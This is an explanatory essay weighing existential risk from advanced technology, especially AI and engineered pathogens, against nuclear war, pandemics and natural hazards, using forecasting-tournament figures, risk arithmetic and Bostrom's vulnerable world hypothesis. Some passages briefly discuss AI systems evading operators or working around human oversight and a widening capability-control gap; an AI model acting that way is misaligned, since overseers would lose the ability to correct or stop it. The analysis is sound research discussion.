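# Is advanced technology beyond human control a greater existential danger than pandemics, natural disasters or nuclear war?

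## What is being compared

Existential risk research is the study of events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The candidates include asteroid strikes, supervolcanic eruptions, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Academic interest in them as a single class of problem has grown mostly over the past two decades. A common belief in the field is that the worst danger comes from powerful technologies, which arrive faster than societies can foresee their effects or govern them. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of this literature, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) report that many experts think the greatest risks are human-made and still lie ahead.

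A different definition of catastrophe, or a different choice of which technologies to include, can easily change how these dangers rank without any new evidence about the world.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Researchers define "extinction" in different ways. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use it literally, to mean that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. The Forecasting Research Institute used a slightly broader definition in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent about four months estimating the chances of various disasters. The participants were subject experts and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. As Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute, the organisers counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction.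 This threshold does not address whether the survivors could rebuild.

Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity must die out eventually, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe. She also would not worry if our descendants slowly evolved into another species, or if an equally intelligent and sentient successor replaced us.

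Few researchers consider only extinction. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of potential from which humanity never recovers. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Bostrom grouped the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life with the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Greaves gives examples in which people survive. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world forever, or extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can feed. Sienicki and Sienicki add permanent disempowerment, which a count of deaths would miss because humanity loses any real say over its future, and any realistic way of getting it back, possibly while living in material comfort.

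The word "never" makes this broader concept hard to apply. Suppose a regime took over the world and looked unshakeable. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, then, as Greaves notes, nobody living under the regime could be certain that one had happened, because the regime might still fall. She suggests judging an event by how far it lowers the *expected* value of the future, which people can at least assess at the time. Forecasters have not found a similar solution. *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum posts by a Forecasting Research Institute author, describes his struggle to write satisfactory criteria for when humanity's long-term potential has been lost.

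This is why the tournament asked about extinction. The best-known individual estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). They often appear beside the tournament's numbers, but they cover existential catastrophe rather than extinction, and they run to 2120 rather than 2100.

A global catastrophe is an event that gravely harms humanity worldwide. The tournament's organisers defined it as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, or about 800 million people today. The influenza pandemic of 1918 would not have qualified, since it killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population on the estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite. The median superforecaster put the total chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 9.05%, and the total chance of extinction, which uses the 5,000-person threshold, at 1%.

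Other writers define these terms differently. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, reserves "global catastrophe" for events that would significantly reduce the long-run expected value of civilization, measured over astronomical stretches of time. This is close to what most of his colleagues call existential. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes the definitions that Congress adopted in 2022, under which only a risk of human extinction counts as existential. A permanent collapse with survivors would fall under "global catastrophic risk", a category that the U.S. Senate's report on the bill, *Senate Report 117-254*, describes as ranging from serious harm to civilization to its destruction.

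### A war that kills five billion people

Nuclear war shows how much the comparison depends on where these lines are drawn. Xia and colleagues, climate and food modellers whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins summarise, estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people. Most would die in a famine after smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. A rival team predicts less smoke and a milder outcome, but this report assumes the higher figure here for the sake of argument.

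This war would kill more than 60% of humanity and leave about three billion people alive. If the deaths occurred within five years, they would far exceed the tournament's threshold for a global catastrophe, which is 10% of humanity. The war would still come nowhere near the extinction threshold of about 5,000 survivors.

Whether a nuclear war that kills five billion people is an *existential* catastrophe depends on what happens over the following centuries. If the survivors' descendants rebuild, Bostrom would class the war as an "endurable" disaster, which he distinguished from an "acceptable" one. If they stay at subsistence level and advanced civilization never returns, the war is one of Greaves's examples of an existential catastrophe.

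How likely recovery would be is a real point of dispute. Baum reports that Bostrom and Ord both think survivors of a collapse would very probably recover in most cases, while a more detailed analysis that he and his colleagues published in 2019 is less optimistic. He expresses the stakes as a weight:

w(c) = (expected long-term loss from catastrophe c) ÷ (expected long-term loss from extinction)

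Extinction has a weight of 1. If a civilization-ending nuclear war is ten times as likely as extinction from some other cause, the war matters more in the long run when its weight is above 0.1. Nobody has measured that weight, so much of the disagreement between people who fear nuclear war most and people who fear AI most is about whether civilization would recover.

Some critics reject this way of sorting disasters. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom set the bar for "existential" needlessly high and so put mass suffering on a planetary scale in a lesser class. This is a good objection to anyone who treats "not existential" as "not urgent", but permanent outcomes still need a separate word.

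### Technology on both sides of the comparison

People usually compare dangerous technology with natural disasters, pandemics and nuclear war. These categories overlap. Nuclear weapons are advanced technology, and so are engineered pathogens (ones that people have modified or made), which could start a pandemic.

Researchers sort the dangers in incompatible ways. Greaves groups nuclear weapons with synthetic biology and AI as new or anticipated technologies. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) puts nuclear conflict in a separate category, between natural causes such as supervolcanoes and "emerging threats" such as a superintelligent AI whose goals conflict with ours. The classification of pandemics varies even more. Baum analyses natural pandemics alongside asteroids and volcanoes, while *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* groups pandemics in general with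 nuclear war and AI as risks that arise from within human society.

Hazards are usually classified by their origin. A natural hazard, such as an asteroid, arises independently of human activity, while human activity creates an anthropogenic hazard, such as a nuclear arsenal. Baum makes this distinction but argues against relying on it, because human choices greatly affect how many people a natural hazard kills.

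With the terms fixed, the claim turns out to have three readings, and they are far apart.

The broadest version of the claim is that all human-made dangers together outweigh all natural ones. This puts nuclear war in the same group as AI, so the two are not compared. This version is the easiest to defend but shows the least, because a very low risk from asteroids has no bearing on whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

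A narrower version of the question compares new technologies, chiefly AI and engineered pathogens, with nuclear weapons, which have existed since 1945. Both are human-made and recent, so humanity's long record of surviving natural hazards is not enough to determine which is the greater danger.

The third version is about control: technologies that nobody can control against technologies that people control in part. Nuclear weapons belong to the partly controlled group. States own them and have cut the world's stock from a peak of more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500. The fear about AI is loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Sienicki and Sienicki write the underlying idea as a "capability-control gap":

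G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens. The formula is a way of organising questions, and its inventors acknowledge its limits. Neither quantity has an agreed unit. The gap might also widen and still leave a comfortable margin of safety, or already be unsafe while staying constant.

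Loss of control also covers fewer cases than people tend to assume. If someone uses an AI system to plan an attack, the system may work exactly as its user intends. The deaths would then count as deaths from new technology, even though nobody had lost control of the AI. If the attack used a pathogen that AI had helped design, estimates for AI and for engineered pandemics could both include the same deaths, and adding the estimates would count those deaths twice.

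### "Greater" in which sense

Two people who agree on the definitions and on which technologies they mean can still rank the dangers differently, because "greater danger" can refer to the chance of extinction, the expected deaths, or where the next dollar for prevention should go.

In the tournament, for example, the median superforecaster put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 4% from nuclear weapons and 2.13% from AI. The order reversed for extinction, with 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear weapons. These forecasts are consistent. They imply that nuclear war is more likely than AI to kill hundreds of millions of people but less likely to kill everyone.

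Expected deaths are calculated by multiplying each possible death toll by its probability. Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, applied this measure to physics experiments that might conceivably destroy the Earth. With about six billion people alive, a one-in-six-billion chance of destroying the Earth amounts to one expected death, so he argued that a risk must be far smaller than that to be called negligible.

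The same arithmetic, applied roughly to the superforecasters' medians, gives a less stable result than either of their own rankings. If the population is eight billion and every catastrophe short of extinction kills only the minimum 10%, AI comes to about 44 million expected deaths and nuclear weapons to about 37 million. But a nuclear war might kill far more than the minimum, and nuclear weapons move ahead once the typical toll of a non-extinction catastrophe, from either cause, passes about 1.1 billion. The forecasters never had to state that toll. These figures only illustrate how sensitive the order is to it, because subtracting one median forecast from another is not strictly valid.

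A risk's priority for action depends on how dangerous it is, how much others already spend on it and whether more money would help. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, and the time of 100 extra researchers. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a global catastrophe. The organisers then asked how participants would divide $50 billion if nobody yet spent anything on prevention. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of that money to nuclear risk. Hadshar explains the difference by saying that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin.

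### From a yearly chance to a century's

Some sources give risks per year and others per century. The link between them is the hazard rate, written h: the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If h stays constant, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, the chance of getting through two is (1 − h)², and the chance of getting through a hundred is (1 − h)^100. The risk over a century is whatever remains:

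century risk = 1 − (1 − h)^100

If the hazard rate is 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving the century is 0.9999^100, or about 0.990, so the century risk is about 1%. Multiplying the annual rate by 100 gives almost the same answer for rates this small, but it overstates the risk for larger ones. At 1% a year, the century risk is about 63%, while multiplication would give 100%.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* uses the formula in reverse to turn forecasts for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100 into yearly rates. The superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction over that period becomes about 1 in 7,800 a year.

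All of this assumes that the danger stays the same from year to year. That assumption suits a state risk, which is danger that accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, such as the existence of nuclear arsenals. It poorly suits a transition risk, which is danger incurred in passing through a change, such as the introduction of a new technology, because that danger may be close to zero beforehand and then high for a while. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats engineered pathogens this way, with no risk of extinction until a "time of perils" begins and a constant yearly risk from then on. The timing changes the yearly figure, since a 1% risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year if spread over a century, but about 1 in 1,000 a year if it all falls within a single decade.

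### What kind of evidence each danger has

Researchers can estimate the risk from natural hazards by counting craters, traces of past eruptions and large asteroids found in telescope surveys, and from the long survival of the human lineage. For past natural pandemics they have death tolls, though some are very uncertain. There is less evidence on nuclear war because no large exchange has ever taken place, so researchers rely on near-accidents and on climate models that give different results. Estimates for engineered pandemics draw on past weapons programmes and laboratory advances, but rest largely on judgement.

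AI is the hardest case because, although researchers can observe failures in existing systems, the feared catastrophe involves systems more capable than any they have tested. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the main source of information about unprecedented developments is the subjective judgement of experts. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a path to extinction has many steps, from the first failure through its spread to the loss of every chance of recovery, and that evidence for one step is not evidence for the others. A test in which an AI system evades its operators provides evidence about the early steps, but it doesn't show whether anyone could stop such a system outside the test, or whether anyone would survive if they could not.

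## The argument that technology outruns foresight and control

The argument is much older than today's worries about AI. In 1955 Fortune magazine asked prominent Americans, including the Chief Justice, to imagine the United States in 1980. The Free Press recounts that the general tone was cheerful, but an article by John von Neumann stood apart. Von Neumann was a mathematician who had worked on nuclear weapons and sat on the Atomic Energy Commission.

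Von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, argued that industrial societies were running out of room to absorb the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory, as they had since the mid-eighteenth century. The effects of new technology were approaching the size of the planet. Faster transport and communication had let people act over larger areas but had hardly shortened the time they needed to act, because human reaction times and habits stayed the same. He feared that even a minor invention in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure.

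Von Neumann also rejected banning dangerous technologies. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can reliably separate them, and that attempts to keep military science apart from open science succeed for perhaps five years. He thought a ban would need enforcement everywhere, and that a world with an authority capable of that would already have solved its political problems. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He put his hope in a long sequence of small, correct decisions, and in humanity's record of coming through similar tests.

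David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why those small decisions tend to go wrong. While a technology is young, people could change it cheaply, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Because nobody can foresee every mistake, he advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can discover early and correct cheaply.

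In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, focused on the danger from individuals rather than governments. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations. Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would mainly require knowledge, and that their products might copy themselves, so a small group could do enormous damage. The astronomer Martin Rees raised similar fears in *Our Final Century* (2003; US title *Our Final Hour*). Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, quote his estimate that our present civilization has no better than even odds of surviving the century.

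In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant and his colleagues published a book on the pacing problem, the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Marchant said the gap exists because many laws are written as if technology stood still, and because the legislatures, agencies and courts that could revise them have become slower.

Together these writers supply four premises and a conclusion:

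1. Destructive power grows and becomes cheaper, so more people can do more damage.
2. The harms of a new technology are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change.
3. Institutions adapt more slowly than technology does.
4. Some errors are global and irreversible.
5. Therefore humanity cannot rely on learning by trial and error.

Trial and error made many earlier technologies safer. When a boiler exploded, engineers found out why and built the next one stronger. The method works only if people survive the error, identify its cause and act before it happens again on a larger scale.

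### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom (2019) stated the argument most precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn a black ball to luck rather than care. Balls cannot be put back, because humanity cannot un-invent a technology.

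His main example of that luck is the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of metal, some glass and a battery had been enough.

In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, some of the excluded physicists guess the reason. Scientists abroad make the same discovery. Nobody can confiscate all the glass and metal in the world. Extortionists, fanatics and people who want to see what happens destroy many cities. Even if civilization collapses, the danger returns as soon as the survivors' descendants relearn how to make glass and electricity. Nobody in 1933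 could have known that nuclear weapons would not be this easy to make.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this case. It holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines that condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from carrying out a forbidden act.
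- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

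| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type-0 | Responsible people use a technology that has a hidden danger | A physics experiment unexpectedly turns the Earth into "strange matter" |
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups gain the means of mass destruction | Easy nukes |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors gain strong reasons to use mass destruction | A nuclear arms race in which whoever strikes first survives |
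| Type-2b | Very many people each profit from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than the real one |

Type-1 risk depends on how many people have the means to cause a disaster. The formula for a century's risk works here too, with people in place of years and each person's chance of causing a disaster in place of the hazard rate. If that chance is one in a million, the risk is about 0.1% with a thousand capable people and about 63% with a million, and with ten million the disaster is almost certain. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. He suggests that halving their number might cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one willing user or many thousands to devastate civilization with a future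 technology, and a factor of two is small against that range.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is a partial precedent for Type-0. Scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. During the Second World War, scientists had also calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the lithium calculation rather than the atmospheric one.

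These types also show that speed and ignorance are only part of the problem. Two governments in a Type-2a arms race might fully understand the danger and still attack, each fearing that the other would go first, in which case better forecasting would not prevent the attack.

### Does destructive power keep spreading?

Nuclear weapons inspired much of the argument, but they are also good evidence against its first premise. President Kennedy predicted that perhaps 25 states would have them by the end of the 1970s. According to Beard and Bronson, up to 56 states may at some time have been capable of developing a weapons programme, but only ten ever built the weapons, and South Africa later gave them up. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one.

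This was not because nobody wanted such power. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought both nuclear and biological weapons. It tried to weaponise anthrax, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins recount, and carried out local nerve agent attacks, but never came close to causing a global catastrophe.

Proponents reply that nuclear weapons are unusually easy to restrict because they require fissile material, which is hard to make. Biological weapons may have no similar constraint, since advances in biology are reducing the money, expertise and equipment that a dangerous project requires. They also wouldn't need to become very easy to make to be catastrophic. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If such teams could each make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if they could make a pathogen deadly enough, one successful team could kill billions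 with a single release.

So the premise is stronger for biology than for weapons in general. How far it holds in future depends partly on whether the most dangerous technologies will need a rare ingredient, which nobody can predict from past weapons.

Critics can also point out that technology strengthens defence. Doctors can detect outbreaks sooner, better filters can clean the air in buildings, and astronomers may one day be able to deflect an asteroid. Beard and Bronson write that many of the institutes that study existential risk grew out of the view that humanity needs powerful new technologies to reach a safer future, provided it learns to develop them safely.

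Bostrom accepts much of this. His principle of "differential technological development" is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first or soon after. But an attacker may need to succeed only once, and there may be no adequate defence against some weapons at any level of technology. In *Defense in Atomic War*, von Neumann also warned that having a counter to each of an enemy's fifty possible tricks would not be enough, because the defender would have to use the right one almost the instant the trick occurred.

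Technology also makes governments more powerful, which can protect people or endanger them. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what reliably preventing Type-1 disasters might require. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and software would monitor the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output. It could stop many plots, but it could also keep a tyranny in power indefinitely, and Greaves counts a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges the danger and declines to say whether the surveillance would be worth it overall.

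### Foresight and false alarms

People foresaw several of the largest dangers very early, which counts against Collingridge's premise about foresight. Beard and Bronson trace the idea of self-improving machines that wipe out humanity to an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler. The chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out the basic principles of human-caused warming in 1896. In June 1945, before the first atomic bomb fell on a city, scientists connected with the Manhattan Project predicted a dangerous and costly nuclear arms race.

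In 2024 leading biologists gave a warning at an even earlier stage of a technology's development, calling for a halt to research aimed at creating "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the biologists feared such bacteria would evade both predators and immune systems and spread widely.

But an early warning helps only if people can tell it from mistaken ones, and the same thinkers tend to produce both. Arrhenius expected industry to take centuries to change the air noticeably. Von Neumann suspected in 1955 that carbon dioxide had already warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, but he offered this as a sign that people might learn to control the climate. He thought they would probably begin within a few decades, and that energy might be free by then. Several of his predictions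 turned out wrong, as he had warned that most first guesses about technological change do.

Some warnings have also failed to come true. Joy worried that self-replicating nanomachines might spread like pollen and destroy the living world, a scenario that the engineer Eric Drexler had described in 1986 and that became known as "grey goo". Nobody has built such machines, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins still list the technology behind them, atomically precise manufacturing, as existing only in theory. In 1968 Paul and Anne Ehrlich warned that overpopulation could cause hundreds of millions of people to starve. Famine on that scale did not follow, and researchers increasingly expect the world's population to peak this century.

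These failures should lower anyone's confidence in a specific prediction of disaster, including one about AI. They give no reason to trust foresight more, because a false alarm is also a failed forecast. They also aren't all the same kind of failure. The population did grow, which tested the Ehrlichs' prediction, but Joy's remains untested because nobody has built self-replicating nanomachines.

### When institutions caught up

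The premise that institutions are slow has several well-known counterexamples. In 1974 biologists who had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment rules matched to its estimated danger. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as experience accumulated.

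Asilomar came closest to solving the Collingridge dilemma, since the researchers acted before they had evidence of harm. Their case was also easier than later ones because few laboratories could do the work, most of the people involved knew each other, and no large industry yet depended on the result.

The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, succeeded even though control came late. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and later to phase it out. An industry had grown up around CFCs, but manufacturers could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost. There was also some luck. CFCs are very potent greenhouse gases, and Bostrom points out that their delayed effect on the climate could have been dramatic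 if industry had found far more uses for them.

Arms control has the longest and most uneven record. Governments agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Beard and Bronson say that scientists' conferences, which kept communication open during the Cold War, laid vital groundwork for all three. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles took 2,692 of them out of service, and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty eventually led to the removal of about 80% of nuclear weapons.

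Some of this progress did not last. The Soviet Union ran a secret, illegal biological weapons programme, and the 1987 missile treaty has since collapsed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project scientists, uses a "Doomsday Clock" to show how great it thinks the overall danger is. It set the clock at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 and at 90 seconds in 2023. These settings are judgements rather than measurements, but treaties did lapse between those years.

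In all these cases the speed of institutions mattered only in relation to the speed of the harm. One way to write the condition for successful control is

t(notice) + t(respond) < t(irreversible)

where the left side is the time people need to recognise a danger and act on it, and the right side is the time until nobody can undo the damage. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. That was slow, but ozone loss builds up gradually, so it was fast enough. Eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the partial test ban, and the world had those years only because no nuclear war began in the meantime.

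Bostrom worries about cases in which governments would have only days or even hours to react. For example, a laboratory might publish a result and a blogger then explain how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Legislatures don't work that fast, so the preparations would have to exist beforehand.

Climate change is a different and more discouraging kind of failure, because there was plenty of time to act. Scientists had reached a consensus on human-caused warming by the 1980s and governments signed a framework convention in 1992, but Beard and Bronson describe how a small number of vested interests worked consistently to undermine that consensus. Institutions can also fail because powerful people want them to, which the pacing problem does not explain well.

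### Is the pace a choice?

Technological determinism is the belief that technology advances by its own logic and society can only adapt. Its critics object to the idea that technology "outruns" anybody, because people fund research, build products and decide when to release them, and they can decide otherwise. For example, dozens of states could have pursued nuclear weapons but never built any.

A commenter in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* raises the same complaint about the urn, which makes disaster seem inevitable for anyone who keeps drawing balls. The commenter notes that Bostrom does not claim this. Bostrom concedes that the metaphor needs repair. He suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, tying some of them together, and replacing the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors competing for gold and glory.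 He adds that even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, the order of arrival still matters.

Competition among developers is the hardest problem for critics of this argument. Von Neumann expected bans to reward those who broke them, because when one country bans a technology, its rivals gain more from developing it. Bostrom imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance that the first test would burn up the atmosphere, and had known that ten years of study would settle the question. They would surely have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would accept the risk.

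The history of the Manhattan Project partly supports each side. Many of its scientists had justified their work by the danger of a German bomb, but they carried on after Germany's defeat. The race with Germany therefore explains why the project started better than it explains why it continued.

The critics are right that people choose the pace. But for the most competitive technologies, several rivals have to agree on it, and each needs some assurance that the others will keep to the agreement. The argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about present-day institutions than about the nature of technology, so better institutions could make it false.

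### From losing control to losing everything

Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that technology threatens humanity's existence. An error can be global and irreversible without being existential. Leaded petrol harmed a great many people around the world for decades before governments removed it, but it never threatened civilization. Climate change is far more serious and in many respects irreversible, but according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both judge the direct risk of extinction from it to be very low. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also cite researchers who think the worst cases of climate change need much more study.

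The argument also requires that at least one technology that escapes control could cause an existential catastrophe, and that this is reasonably likely to happen. This is a demanding claim, because a catastrophe could cause extinction only if it reached people in almost every environment on Earth and human efforts to understand it and respond failed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that many of the dangers they review could cause a global catastrophe but would be unlikely to wipe out the species on their own.

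The best-known statements of the argument often make a weaker claim than this premise. Rees's even odds are for the survival of our present civilization, which could end without human extinction. Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He chose this threshold because a disaster of that size would be enough to justify drastic preventive measures. He treats the existential version as a separate hypothesis, so someone could accept the vulnerable world hypothesis and still think human extinction very improbable.

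The comparison with natural hazards also depends on how severe a catastrophe must be to count. Bostrom thinks technological dangers plausibly outweigh natural ones, but he finds this less clear for devastation than for existential catastrophe. The argument gives even less basis for ranking technologies against each other. Von Neumann was writing largely about nuclear weapons, and Bostrom uses them as the main illustration for two of his four types of vulnerability. Someone who accepts every premise therefore has reason to fear both nuclear war and AI, but the argument doesn't show that AI is the greater danger.

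Anyone who ranks AI or engineered organisms as the greatest danger has to argue from what they could do. Proponents argue that mirror bacteria could spread through the environment while resisting the natural defences of people, animals and plants, and that a highly capable AI system with the wrong goals might work around human oversight that interfered with those goals. Such a system could react to what people do, unlike smoke from a nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins suggest that technologies nobody has developed yet plausibly pose the greatest direct risk of extinction, because the most destructive technologies appeared recently and they expect science to keep advancing. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't establish what the next such technology will be, how likely it is to escape control, or whether anyone would survive it.

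## Whether faster development raises total risk

Slowing technological development could ease the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than institutions can govern it, but it would also prolong humanity's exposure to existing dangers that add up over time (state risk). Whether slowing down would make the world safer depends on how much of the total danger is state risk and how much is transition risk, which comes from the change itself.

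State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, whereas transition risk comes from taking a particular step. If switching on a highly capable AI system has a fixed 2% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance is 2% whether people do it this year or in thirty years. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that faster progress reduces state risk by shortening the exposure. Faster progress doesn't reduce transition risk in this way, and may increase it if people skip tests to save time.

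Suppose that the world faces a background risk of 0.1% a year and must get through three risky inventions, each with a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Suppose also that the third invention ends the background danger. If the whole path takes 100 years, the chance of surviving it is

0.999^100 × 0.98^3 ≈ 0.905 × 0.941 ≈ 0.852

which leaves a total risk of about 14.8%. The same path in 50 years has half the exposure to background risk. The result then depends on what haste does to the inventions.

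| Length of the path | Risk from each invention | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2% | 14.8% |
| 50 years | 2% | 10.5% |
| 50 years, with haste | 4% | 15.8% |

The two effects cancel when haste raises the risk of each invention to about 3.6%. Below that, the faster path is safer.

The argument for speed depends heavily on the assumption that the background danger ends after the third invention. If it continued, the fast path would have the same 14.8% risk over a full century as the slow one, and hurrying would not reduce the risk. Giving up the inventions altogether would lower the century's risk to about 9.5%, but the background danger would never end, and the total risk would pass 14.8% after about 160 years and keep rising.

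### How growth could buy safety

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who once worked at OpenAI, argue that speeding up technology as a whole usually lowers total risk. In an earlier version that he wrote alone (2020), Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

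In one model, the hazard rate, or yearly risk of catastrophe, depends only on the level of technology. If that risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, so speed cannot make it more likely. If it eventually does, faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. A shock that returned the world to its condition in 1924 might make the yearly risk much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

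This simple version gives no reason to expect that the hazard will fall. Their main model tries to supply one. With h for the hazard rate, its central equation is

h_t = k · A_t^α · x_t^β

where

- h_t is the hazard rate at time t;
- A_t is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume;
- x_t is the share of that possible consumption that people keep, so that 1 − x_t is what they give up for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a risky production process;
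- α is how strongly better technology raises the hazard;
- β is how strongly giving up consumption lowers it;
- k is a constant that sets the overall scale.

With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same, while halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology but kept its consumption constant would halve x, and so would halve its hazard overall.

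An imaginary planner chooses x to get the highest expected welfare, with the future discounted. The choice depends heavily on a number written γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls to a half if γ is 1 and to a quarter if γ is 2. In a poor society extra consumption is worth a great deal, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. In a rich one, further consumption adds little and there is a more valuable future to lose. The planner then pays for safety up to the point where

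C^(1−γ) = β · h · V

Here C is consumption and V is the value of civilization's future. The left side is the gain from a small proportional increase in consumption, and the right side is the damage from the extra hazard that comes with it. If γ is greater than 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer while V levels off, so h has to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

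The hazard must also fall quickly enough that X, its total over all future time, is finite. Otherwise the chance of surviving indefinitely, e^(−X), is zero. In the model, X is finite when γ is greater than 1. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which adds up without limit, and when γ is below 1, the hazard settles at some level above zero. In both cases a catastrophe is eventually certain, however carefully the planner acts.

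Trammell and Aschenbrenner also ran a simulation with γ at 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a present hazard of about 0.1% a year. In the simulation, the hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from today onwards is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They took γ and the growth rate from the economic literature but chose the other values to match a commonly cited hazard and to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% isn't a forecast.

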